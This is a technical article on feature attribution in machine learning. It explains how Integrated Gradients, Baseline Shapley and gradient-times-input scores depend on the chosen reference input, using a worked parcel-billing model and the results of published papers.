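# Quantities in feature attribution that do not depend on the reference input

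## What is a reference input, and why do attribution scores depend on it?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques that explain one output of a machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of numbers, its input features, and returns a number such as a predicted temperature, a price or the score for one class of image. An attribution method divides responsibility for that number among the features by giving each one a score, which is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Developers use these scores to look for faults in a model, and can also use them to give a user a reason for a decision.

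Raising and lowering are comparisons, so many methods compare the input with a second one, called the reference input, or reference. Many papers call it the baseline. F denotes the model, x = (x1, …, xn) the input whose output needs explaining, and r = (r1, …, rn) the reference. The attribution score A_i(x, r) is the number the method gives feature i for the output at x, relative to r.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued for using a reference input because people who blame something for an outcome implicitly compare it with a case in which that thing was absent. The reference stands for that absence. They suggested a black image for image classifiers and, for text models, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent the words. But most features are never absent. A pixel always has some brightness and a loan applicant always has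 some age, so the analyst has to choose values to stand for absence, and the scores change with the choice.

### From two inputs to a list of scores

For a linear model, F = b1·x1 + … + bn·xn, the natural score for input i is b_i·(x_i − r_i), the slope times the change from the reference. Curved models have no single slope. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the example of a firm whose spending is the product of the amount it buys, the foreign price and the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the partial derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5, far more than the actual rise of 86.

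Path methods avoid the error by taking the slopes along the whole way from r to x. Choose a path γ(t) with γ(0) = r and γ(1) = x. At each small step, multiply the change in feature i by the partial derivative at that point of the path, and add up the products:

A_i(x, r) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(γ(t)) · γ_i′(t) dt

Integrated Gradients is the path method whose path is the straight line, γ(t) = r + t(x − r). Its formula is then

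A_i(x, r) = (x_i − r_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(r + t(x − r)) dt

which is the change in the feature times the average slope along the line. For a deep network, software replaces the integral with a sum; Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps usually enough.

Baseline Shapley needs no derivatives. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players, and treats the features as the players. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in S take their values from x and all others take theirs from r. Now start at r and switch the features to their x values one at a time, in some order, noting how much each switch changes the output. The score of feature i is its average change over all n! orders:

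A_i(x, r) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over the sets that leave out i. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the relation to Integrated Gradients geometrically. Baseline Shapley averages over routes along the edges of the box with corners r and x, and Integrated Gradients takes the diagonal. The two can disagree. For the cube of x1 + x2 at (5, 1), with reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, and Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

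### The rules that the scores obey

Researchers judge attribution methods by axioms, four of which matter here. A method satisfies completeness if its scores always sum to F(x) − F(r). It satisfies linearity if its scores for a weighted sum of two models, αF + βG, are the same weighted sum of its scores for F and for G. The dummy axiom (also called "Sensitivity(b)", among other names) requires a score of zero for any unused feature, meaning one whose value never affects the output, whatever the other features are. Symmetry requires that if swapping the values of two features never changes the output, the two features receive equal scores whenever their values are equal in x and also equal in r.

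Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley satisfy all four. Most of what follows relies on completeness, which has a short proof. Along a path, the chain rule makes the sum of the integrands equal to the rate at which F(γ(t)) changes, so the integrals add up to F(x) − F(r). For Baseline Shapley, each order of switching leads from F(r) to F(x), so the changes along the way also add up to F(x) − F(r). Path methods need the derivatives to exist almost everywhere along the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of max(x1, x2) with r = (0, 0) and x = (1, 1). The straight line from r to x runs along the kink, where the partial derivatives do not exist, so Integrated Gradients is undefined.

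None of the four axioms determines which reference to use. Each is a condition on the scores for a given input x and reference r, and the premise of symmetry itself includes r. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example with the model x1·x2 and the input (1, 1), where the features are interchangeable and have the same value. With reference (0, 0), each feature scores 1/2. With reference (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, which symmetry allows because the features now have different values in the reference.

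The theorems about which methods the axioms permit take r as given, so they do not help to choose it either. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the unused-feature rule and a requirement that scores depend only on the function, not on its implementation. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this claim is false as stated. The theorem behind it comes from the study of cost sharing and covers only functions that never decrease, but a neural network's output can decrease. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if the model never decreases on the way from r to x. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since given four sets of axioms that single out Integrated Gradients.

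### A worked model

A model with two features is enough to show the dependence in full. Let

F = 2·x1 + x1·x2, at x = (2, 3).

F can represent the bill for posting x1 parcels, each of which costs 2 in handling and x2 in postage. Posting two parcels at a postage of 3 each costs F(2, 3) = 4 + 6 = 10. The numbers below follow from the formulas above and do not come from a publication.

The partial derivatives are 2 + x2 for the number of parcels and x1 for the postage. Both are linear, so their average along the straight line is their value at its midpoint, where x1 is (2 + r1)/2 and x2 is (3 + r2)/2. Integrated Gradients therefore gives, for any reference,

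A_1 = (2 − r1) · (2 + (3 + r2)/2)

A_2 = (3 − r2) · (2 + r1)/2

For r = (0, 0), the scores are 2 · (2 + 1.5) = 7 and 3 · 1 = 3. For r = (1, 1), they are 1 · (2 + 2) = 4 and 2 · 1.5 = 3. For r = (3, 0), they are −1 · (2 + 1.5) = −3.5 and 3 · 2.5 = 7.5. We can use completeness to check each pair of scores.

| Reference r | F(r) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum of scores | F(x) − F(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
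| (0, 0) | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | −3.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

Baseline Shapley gives the same scores. With r = (3, 0), the bill starts at 6. Switching the number of parcels first brings the bill to F(2, 0) = 4, a change of −2, and switching the postage then adds 6. Switching the postage first brings the bill to F(3, 3) = 15, a change of 9, and switching the number of parcels then subtracts 5. The averages are −3.5 for the number of parcels and 7.5 for the postage. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods coincide exactly for functions that are the sum of a multilinear part, in which no term contains a feature to a higher power than one, and an additive part, which is a sum of functions of one feature each. The parcel model is multilinear, so the two methods agree on it.

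The scores still depend on the choice of path, though. Each of the two switching orders is a path method, and for r = (3, 0) they give (−2, 6) and (−5, 9). The analyst has to fix both the reference and the method to determine the scores.

### The reference fixes the question

The three rows of the table do not contradict each other, because each uses a different comparison. With r = (0, 0), the scores explain how a bill of 10 arises from no parcels and no postage. With r = (1, 1), they might explain why this month's bill is 7 higher than last month's, when the firm sent one parcel at a postage of 1. With r = (3, 0), the comparison is with a month of three parcels and free postage. The firm has since sent one parcel fewer, which lowered the bill, and has started to pay postage, which raised it. The number of parcels therefore gets a score of −3.5, even though sending more parcels would raise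 the bill at any non-negative postage. A negative score describes the move from r to x, and it is easy to misread as the direction in which the model responds.

In some applications, the question determines the reference. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), which attributes changes in business measures to their components, uses the previous month or year as the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant whom a model has refused a loan. An explanation is more useful to her if it covers only what she can change, so the reference can share her age, which gives age a score of zero. They concede that someone must then choose the reference and readers must keep it in mind. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) studies microscope scans of tissue, using patches from tumour-free slides as the reference for slides with a tumour. It rejects the zero vector, which may carry an unintended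 meaning in the space where the model represents the patches, and the average of the data, which often favours the more common class.

A conventional reference also sets a particular comparison, which may not be the one the analyst intended. With a black image as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, because the factor x_i − r_i is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is awkward when explaining a classifier that has to recognise a blackbird.

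Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, show the same effect in a network trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from the study of convection whose solutions trace a shape with two lobes. They computed Integrated Gradients scores across the whole shape with two references. When the reference was the long-run mean state, the two lobes had roughly similar scores. When it was an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe, scores were close to zero near that edge and grew towards the right lobe. Their maps add up absolute values over the three outputs, so they show the size of the scores but not their sign. Even so, they rightly conclude that a variable may look important simply because its value lies far from the reference.

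### Why completeness forces the dependence

No attribution method that satisfies completeness can produce scores that are independent of the reference input. This follows from the definition of completeness, but it is not a published theorem.

Suppose that a complete method gives x the same scores for two references, r and s. The sums of the scores are then equal, so F(x) − F(r) = F(x) − F(s), which gives F(r) = F(s). Therefore, if the model's outputs at two references differ, at least one score must differ too. A complete method could give the same scores for every reference only if F were constant, in which case there would be no difference in output to explain. This argument uses only completeness, not any property of the path or the Shapley formula.

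It also gives a minimum size for the change. Going from r to s changes the sum of the scores by F(r) − F(s), so with n features at least one score must change by |F(r) − F(s)|/n or more. The parcel model's outputs at (0, 0) and (3, 0) differ by 6, so at least one score must change by 3 or more. The actual changes are much larger, −10.5 and 4.5, and partly cancel in the sum.

The converse does not hold, since two references with equal outputs can give different scores. A common recommendation, made by Sundararajan and colleagues, is to choose a reference at which the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. In the parcel model, both (0, 0) and (0, 5) meet that condition, because sending no parcels costs nothing at any postage. The scores are 7 and 3 for r = (0, 0), but 2 · (2 + 4) = 12 and −2 · 1 = −2 for r = (0, 5). Both pairs sum to 10. The postage score changes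 sign because the postage rises from 0 to 3 in the first comparison and falls from 5 to 3 in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend that the reference convey a complete absence of signal, which is a judgement about the subject matter that cannot be derived from F.

Scores depend on the reference even when features do not interact, that is, when no feature's effect depends on another's value. An additive model, F = c + f_1(x1) + … + f_n(xn), has no interactions. Sun and Sundararajan prove that for such a model, f_i(x_i) − f_i(r_i) is the only score that satisfies linearity, the unused-feature rule and completeness. This score depends on the feature's own reference value but not on those of other features. With interaction, the score also depends on the other features' reference values. In the parcel model, the handling charge contributes 2 · (2 − r1) to A_1, which depends only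 on r1, while the product term contributes (2 − r1)(3 + r2)/2, which also depends on r2.

A method can avoid depending on a reference input by not satisfying completeness. One example is the local gradient, the list of partial derivatives at x. Averaging the scores over many references does not remove the dependence, because the average depends on which references are included.

### Three strengths of invariance

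The scores of a complete method cannot all stay the same when the reference changes, so a claim that a finding is independent of the reference needs to be precise. There are three versions of this claim, which differ in strength.

In the strongest form of independence, a value is the same for every reference. For example, if we add parcel colour to the parcel model as a third feature and F does not depend on it, its score is zero under both Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley for every r.

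A weaker claim is that a value is the same for every reference in a stated class. If r1 = 2, the factor 2 − r1 makes A_1 zero for any r2, as with the loan applicant's age in the example above. In an additive model, the score of feature i is the same for all references that share one value of r_i. There must be a reason for choosing the class, because it is always possible to collect references after the fact on which a score happens to agree. For example, the score of x2 is 3 exactly when (3 − r2)(2 + r1) = 6. Two references in the table, (0, 0) and (1, 1), happen to satisfy this equation, but nobody would have had a reason to choose the class it defines in advance.

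The weakest claim is that only the sign of a score, or the order of the features, stays the same while the values change. For all references with 0 ≤ r1 < 2 and 0 ≤ r2 < 3, both scores are positive, although A_1 ranges from just above 0 to just below 10. For the reference (3, 0), which lies outside this range, A_1 is negative. The general rule behind this, which Sun and Sundararajan call Conditional Nonnegativity, is that if F never decreases in feature i between r and x, and x_i is at least r_i, then the score of feature i is not negative. The order of the features also depends on the reference in this model, since x1 has the larger score for (0, 0) and (1, 1) but the smaller one for (3, 0). A claim about sign or order therefore needs a stated range of references, as a claim about values does.

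Some published claims of robustness fit none of these descriptions. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares methods on 500 ImageNet photographs with three references: a zero image, an image of average colour and a blurred copy of the input. It rates the resulting score maps by DiffID, a quality metric on which higher is better. Integrated Gradients gets 0.156, 0.272 and 0.304, and the paper's own method, which follows a different path, gets 0.345, 0.325 and 0.314. The paper concludes that its path is robust to the choice of reference. The figures support that for the quality of the maps on this metric, but two maps with different scores can earn the same rating. For any complete method, the scores must differ whenever the network's output at the two references differs.

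## Which facts about attribution scores hold for every reference input?

Completeness prevents the scores from ignoring the reference, but it also supplies a quantity that never changes. Moving F(r) to the other side gives

F(r) + A_1(x, r) + … + A_n(x, r) = F(x)

and the right-hand side does not contain r. In the parcel model, the left-hand side is the bill of 10 for every reference. The identity is a good test of software, because an Integrated Gradients program that uses too few steps will usually miss F(x). It is no test of how a method divides the change among the features. A rule that gave the whole of F(x) − F(r) to the first feature would pass.

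*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) treats completeness as a decomposition of the model. When r is fixed and x varies, each score is a function of x, and these functions plus the constant F(r) add up to F. With r = (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the parcel model into x1·(2 + x2/2) and x1·x2/2. With r = (1, 1), the pieces are the constant 3, (x1 − 1)(2.5 + x2/2) and (x2 − 1)(x1 + 1)/2. The pieces differ between the two references, but both sets add up to the same function, 2·x1 + x1·x2.

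### Features that the model never uses

A feature that never affects the output, such as parcel colour, scores zero for every reference input. Its partial derivative is zero everywhere, and switching it from its reference value r_i to its actual value x_i never changes the output.

For a feature to score zero, the output only needs to be insensitive to it on the box with corners at the reference r and the input x. Sun and Sundararajan state this local version as a separate axiom and note that all path methods satisfy it. A feature can therefore score zero even if the model uses it outside that box. Suppose a courier charges 1 for each kilogram above 10. For a parcel of 8 kilograms, weight scores 0 when the reference is 0 kilograms and −5 when the reference is 15.

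Some methods that use the Shapley formula lack even the basic property that features the model ignores get a score of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi analyse a variant with no reference input, in which v(S) is the model's average output over the data points that share x's values for the features in S. In one of their examples, the model squares one feature and ignores the other. Nearly all the data points have small values for both features, but one rare point has the value 5 for both. The model's output at that point is 25, and its average output is 2.5. The variant gives each feature half of the difference, 11.25, because either value is enough to identify the point in these data. They also found that, for a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, the variant gave the unused features non-zero scores, whereas Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

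Suppose an attribution method is linear and gives a score of zero to any feature the model does not use. If two models differ only by a function that does not involve feature i, then feature i has the same score in both, for every reference. In particular, adding a constant to the output changes no score.

### Shifts and changes of unit

A model that takes temperature in Fahrenheit can be rewritten to take it in Celsius, and the scores should not depend on which version the analyst explains. The axiom of affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same if we replace feature i with c·x_i + d, where c is not zero, in both the input and the reference, and adjust the model to undo the conversion before computing its output. With c = 1, this covers shifting the input, the reference and the model together by a constant.

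Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because the conversion multiplies the change x_i − r_i by c, divides the partial derivative by c, and keeps straight lines straight. Baseline Shapley satisfies it because the converted model has the same output as the original at every corner of the box. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that a path method satisfies the axiom only if every path is a stretched and shifted copy of the path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1).

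Analysts have to convert the reference in the same way as the data, which is easy to overlook. They often rescale their data so that each feature has mean zero, and then use the zero vector as the reference. After rescaling, the zero vector represents the average input, so the reference has changed. If the average month in the parcel example is (1, 1), the zero vector gives scores of 7 and 3 before rescaling and 4 and 3 afterwards.

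Baseline Shapley is invariant to non-linear re-encodings of a feature, such as taking a logarithm, as well as to changes of unit. As Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) observe in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, this is because its scores depend only on outputs at the corners of the box. Integrated Gradients scores can change, because re-encoding turns the method's straight line into a different path. Ward and colleagues also mention serial cost sharing, a path method that raises all features at the same rate until each reaches its final value. It is not invariant even to changes of unit. The parcel model shows all three behaviours. The scores below, calculated from the definitions, are for x = (2, 3) and r = (0, 0), with the bill in dollars throughout.

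| Method | Postage in dollars | Postage in cents | Square root of postage in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 | 6 and 4 |
| Serial cost sharing | 6 and 4 | 4.02 and 5.98 | 6.54 and 3.46 |

Developers often take logarithms or roots of skewed features before training, so two teams could fit the same function, explain the same case against the same reference, and still get different Integrated Gradients scores.

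### Additive models

Sun and Sundararajan's result implies that, for an additive model, the axioms allow only the score f_i(x_i) − f_i(r_i) for feature i. Ward and colleagues give a short proof. Linearity lets us score each term as a separate model. In the model f_i(x_i), every feature except i is unused and scores zero. Completeness then gives feature i the whole change, f_i(x_i) − f_i(r_i).

Changing the reference from r to s therefore adds f_i(r_i) − f_i(s_i) to the score of feature i, for every input x. Suppose the firm pays postage once per shipment instead of once per parcel, so the bill is 2·x1 + x2. Changing the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 1) then lowers the score of x1 by 2 and the score of x2 by 1 for every shipment. In the original parcel model, the same change lowers the score of x1 by 3 at (2, 3), by 2 at (4, 3) and by 4 at (2, 5), so the amount depends on the shipment.

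For an additive model, plotting feature i's scores against its values for many inputs gives the curve f_i, and the reference determines only the curve's height. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove that SHAP values also recover each f_i up to a constant, even when the features are correlated. SHAP values in their most common form average Baseline Shapley scores over references from the data. If the model has interactions, the points scatter. For example, the SHAP values for age in a nearest-neighbour classifier for an income-prediction task lay around a curve, not on it. Bordt and von Luxburg attribute the scatter to the Shapley formula, which includes interactions in the scores of single features. When they gave each interaction its own term, the term for age depended only on age.

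Few trained models are additive, and whether a model is additive depends on which output the analyst explains. A logistic regression without interaction terms is additive in its log-odds but not in its probability, so changing the reference shifts each feature's score by the same amount for every input only on the log-odds scale.

### A feature that scores zero for every reference

An unused feature scores zero for every reference, but a zero for one reference does not show that a feature is unused. Suppose a model predicts a building's energy use as (x1 − 20)², where x1 is the outdoor temperature, because both heating and cooling use energy. At 25 degrees with a reference of 15 degrees, the temperature scores 25 − 25 = 0, although it is the only feature in the model. With a reference of 20 degrees, it scores 25. Zeros for several references do not show that a feature is unused either. For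 any finite list of references, there is a polynomial in x1 that is zero at the input and at every reference on the list but not elsewhere, so its only feature would score zero each time.

Let F have continuous partial derivatives on a box, or on another convex region with an interior, and fix one input x in it. If the Integrated Gradients score of feature i at x is zero for every reference in the region, then F does not use feature i anywhere in the region. The proof below follows from the formula for Integrated Gradients and does not come from a publication.

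To see this, let the reference move away from x along a ray, r = x + s·v, where v is a direction and s the distance. The straight line from r to x is part of the ray, so the integral can run over the distance u from x:

A_i(x, x + s·v) = −v_i · ∫₀ˢ ∂F/∂x_i(x + u·v) du

Differentiating with respect to s gives

d/ds A_i(x, x + s·v) = −v_i · ∂F/∂x_i(x + s·v)

If a score is zero at every distance, its rate of change is also zero. The partial derivative must therefore be zero at every reference where v_i is not zero, meaning every point whose value of feature i differs from x_i. The points that share the value x_i are limits of such points, so by continuity the partial derivative is zero there too. Because the region is convex, it contains the line segment between any two of its points that differ only in feature i, and F is constant along that segment.

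Requiring continuous derivatives excludes decision trees and networks with kinks. For Baseline Shapley on a box, a similar result holds without any derivatives, though this proof, too, does not come from a publication. Suppose the score of feature i is zero for every reference. When the reference differs from x only in feature i, the score is F(x) − F(r), so switching feature i has no effect while the other features stay at their x values. When the reference also differs in feature j, the score is a weighted average of the effects of switching feature i with feature j at x_j and at r_j. The first effect is zero, so the second must be zero too. Letting one more feature differ at a time extends the argument to all of them.

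Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove a parallel theorem in which the explained input varies and the scores are averages over references from the data. They consider every combination of the values that the features take in the data, even those that never occur together. A feature's SHAP value is zero at all of these points if and only if the model does not use the feature on them. Zeros at the data points alone do not show that the model ignores the feature. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring in the plane, and the first feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring although the output varies with that feature. Computing SHAP values mixes the coordinates of different points, which produces inputs off the ring, and the researchers chose the model's outputs for those inputs so that the effects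 cancel.

Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, they show that if a feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, some function that ignores that feature differs from the model by less than d²·ε in mean square. This bound is loose. With 20 features and ε = 0.001 it is 0.4, but the constant 1/2, which ignores every feature, always differs from such a model by at most 0.25 in mean square. Unless the model has few features, a small nonzero score therefore supports a much weaker conclusion than a score of exactly zero.

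### All references together determine the model

For any complete method, the scores for a fixed input x and reference r sum to F(x) − F(r), so F(r) equals F(x) minus that sum. The scores for every r therefore determine the model's output everywhere, up to the constant F(x). Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley scores cannot determine this constant, because adding a constant to the model's output leaves them unchanged.

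For Integrated Gradients, the scores of a single feature across all references determine the model F up to a function that does not involve that feature. In the parcel model, let the reference move from (2, 3) along the ray (2 − s, 3 − s). The score of x1 is then 5s − s²/2. At s = 1 the reference is (1, 2), and the score is growing at a rate of 5 − 1 = 4, which is the partial derivative 2 + x2 at that reference. Repeating this along other rays gives the partial derivative with respect to x1 at every point, which determines F up to a function that does not involve x1. Adding such a function to F does not change the scores of x1, so they cannot determine F any further.

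How the scores change with the reference is therefore evidence about the model. With r1 = 0, raising r2 from 0 to 5 changes the score of x1 from 7 to 12. In an additive model the score would have stayed the same, so these two scores are enough to show that the number of parcels and the postage interact.

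## Are local gradients free of the reference input?

Each partial derivative in the local gradient is a limit,

∂F/∂x_i(x) = lim (h → 0) [ F(x1, …, x_i + h, …, xn) − F(x) ] / h

and r does not appear in it. The partial derivatives of the parcel model are 2 + x2 and x1, so the gradient at (2, 3) is (5, 2), whether the analyst is comparing the month with an empty one, with last month or with a month of free postage. At this point one more parcel adds 5 to the bill, and one more dollar of postage adds 2.

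The argument from completeness does not apply to the gradient, because its entries do not sum to a difference between two outputs. In their review of explanation methods for the geosciences, Higgs and colleagues likewise argue that any method that splits an output into contributions does so relative to some reference. According to them, only the pure gradient, which describes how the output changes near x, has no reference.

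Scores and gradients measure different things, and they can rank features differently even in a linear model. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments, x1 and x2, that together grow to 1.05·x1 + 10·x2 in ten years. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But someone who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second will end up with $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second (the paper misprints the last figure as 1,000).

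### Gradient times input

To get those contributions, Ancona and colleagues multiply each partial derivative by the value of the feature, x_i · ∂F/∂x_i(x). This method, gradient times input, has no reference in its formula, and software for it does not ask for one. The reference is there all the same, because x_i is the change in the feature from zero. A first-order Taylor expansion makes this explicit:

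F(x) − F(0) ≈ x1 · ∂F/∂x1(x) + … + xn · ∂F/∂xn(x)

For the parcel model, the products are 10 and 6. Their sum of 16 exceeds the bill of 10 because the slopes at x are steeper than those on the path from zero to x.

What zero means depends on how the data is encoded. Suppose the firm records both features as changes from last month, when it sent one parcel at a postage of 1. This month's input becomes (1, 2). The rewritten model still gives a bill of 10 and a gradient of (5, 2), but gradient times input is now (5, 4), which is the gradient multiplied by the change from (1, 1) in the original encoding.

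The same thing happens in the Lorenz-63 system. Higgs and colleagues point out that in raw coordinates the all-zero state is an equilibrium the system never reaches, yet gradient times input explains departures from it. After standardisation, zero is the long-run mean. They place layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in the same family. LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer. In networks built from ReLUs (units that output max(z, 0)), some of its rules come close to gradient times input. Choosing a different rule amounts to choosing a different implicit reference.

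### The constant-shift experiment

An early demonstration of this dependence came from Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The second network has the same weights, and only the biases of its first layer differ. If a first-layer neuron computes w·x + b and m is the shift, the new bias is b − w·m, and

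w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

All later activations, the output and the gradient are therefore the same for each pair of images. Both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations should also match, and call this requirement input invariance.

The raw gradient was the same for both networks, even though the second network's images were shifted down by 1. The attributions from Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet, which also pass signals back through the fixed weights, were the same too. Gradient times input and the tested LRP rule gave different attributions for the two networks. Integrated Gradients also gave different attributions with the zero vector as its reference, but not with a black image, defined as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. That value moves from 0 to −1 along with the images, so the difference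 x − r does not change. The zero vector stays fixed, so it is a black image for the first network and a white one for the second.

A less uniform shift also defeats the black image. When the researchers added a pattern of boxes to every input, a uniformly dark image no longer matched the shifted version of the old reference, and the boxes appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for both references. They could even choose what would appear. To make gradient times input return a chosen picture s for one image, they solved (x_i + m_i) · ∂F/∂x_i(x) = s_i for the shift:

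m_i = s_i / (∂F/∂x_i(x)) − x_i

They used a hand-drawn cat as s and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with both references then showed a cat in the explanation of a digit.

Integrated Gradients satisfies affine scale invariance, so its scores stay the same under any shift of the input, including the cat, if the analyst applies the same shift to the reference. Treating these results as a fault in the method, as some do, is therefore too strong. The gradient stays the same under a shift without this adjustment, although a change of unit rescales it.

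Kindermans and colleagues state that the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet would fail the test for networks with different weights, even if the networks made identical predictions for every input. Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet can fail in this way because they use the weights directly. The claim is wrong for the raw gradient, because two models with the same output everywhere have the same partial derivatives wherever these exist.

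### From the scores back to the gradient

Two identities link the scores to the gradient. Both follow from the definitions and do not come from a publication.

The first is a limit. Dividing an Integrated Gradients score by the change in the feature leaves the average slope along the line from r to x:

A_i(x, r) / (x_i − r_i) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(r + t(x − r)) dt

If the partial derivative is continuous at x, this average tends to ∂F/∂x_i(x) as r approaches x, from whatever direction, as long as r_i differs from x_i. For the parcel model:

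| Reference r | Scores | Scores divided by x_i − r_i |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 7 and 3 | 3.5 and 1 |
| (1, 1) | 4 and 3 | 4 and 1.5 |
| (3, 0) | −3.5 and 7.5 | 3.5 and 2.5 |
| (1.9, 2.9) | 0.495 and 0.195 | 4.95 and 1.95 |
| (1.99, 2.99) | 0.04995 and 0.01995 | 4.995 and 1.995 |

The scores shrink to zero, while the quotients approach (5, 2). Dividing also removes the misleading minus sign for r = (3, 0), which came from the factor x1 − r1, not from the slope.

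How quickly the quotients converge depends on curvature. If the partial derivative changes by at most L per unit of distance, the quotient differs from it by at most L/2 times the distance between r and x. When the gradient changes quickly, even a nearby reference can therefore give a poor estimate of it.

Baseline Shapley has the same limit if the partial derivative is continuous near x. Switching feature i from r_i to x_i moves along one edge of the box between r and x, so the change in output divided by x_i − r_i is the average slope along that edge. As the box shrinks towards x, these averages all tend to the partial derivative at x.

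The second identity holds at any distance. Keep r fixed and differentiate the completeness equation with respect to x_k. The term F(r) does not involve x, so it drops out:

∂A_1/∂x_k + … + ∂A_n/∂x_k = ∂F/∂x_k(x)

For every complete method whose scores are differentiable in x, the derivatives of the scores with respect to a given feature sum to the model's derivative with respect to that feature, which does not depend on the reference r. In the parcel model, the scores are A_1 = (x1 − r1)(2 + (x2 + r2)/2) and A_2 = (x2 − r2)(x1 + r1)/2. At x = (2, 3), their derivatives with respect to x1 are 3.5 and 1.5 for r = (0, 0), 4 and 1 for r = (1, 1), and 3.5 and 1.5 for r = (3, 0), and each pair sums to 5. For the same three references, their derivatives with respect to x2 are 1 and 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and −0.5 and 2.5, and each pair sums to 2.

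So when x changes slightly, the reference affects how much each score changes, but not the total change across the scores. In an additive model, it doesn't affect the individual changes either, because only A_k changes with x_k. The second number in the pairs for x1 measures how the score for postage responds when the number of parcels changes, and it is non-zero only because the two features interact.

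### References in the same linear region

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into regions, and within each region F = w·x + b for fixed weights w and constant b. Each region on which the same units are active is convex, so if r and x lie in one region, the straight line between them does too. The derivative with respect to x_i is w_i all along that line, so the Integrated Gradients score is exactly w_i · (x_i − r_i). Dividing the score by x_i − r_i therefore gives the gradient without taking a limit.

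Baseline Shapley needs a stronger condition, because it evaluates F at the corners of the box, which can lie outside the region. For example, let F = max(x1 + x2, 1) with x = (2, 0) and r = (0, 2). On the line between them x1 + x2 is always 2, so Integrated Gradients gives 2 and −2, and the divided scores are 1 and 1, which match the gradient. But the corner (0, 0) lies below the kink, so Baseline Shapley gives 1.5 and −1.5, and its divided scores are 0.75 and 0.75.

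*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proposes a requirement based on linear regions, called weak dependence. An attribution method satisfies it if its scores depend on x only through the w and b of the region that contains x, so two inputs in the same region have the same scores. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no method can, in general, satisfy both weak dependence and completeness. They allow exceptions, such as when the reference is in the same linear region as the input.

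Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, illustrate the appeal of the property with an example. Their model is x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, 3·x1 + x2 when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. With the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). They call this misleading, since the first feature has three times the weight of the second at both points. The complaint is fair if the user wants to know how the model behaves near x, but the scores correctly describe how the output rose from 0. The second feature had the steeper slope between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that segment makes up most of the line to (1.5, 1.5).

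That paper's remedy is to take references from the neighbourhood of x. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, propose the same and state that path methods satisfy both completeness and weak dependence whenever r and x share a region. This is not literally true, because for a fixed reference the score w_i · (x_i − r_i) still changes as x moves within the region, as it must, because F(x) changes. The proof by Yang and colleagues reaches weak dependence by leaving out the factor x − r. The divided score depends only on the region, but the undivided scores have this property only if the reference moves with the input so that x − r stays constant.

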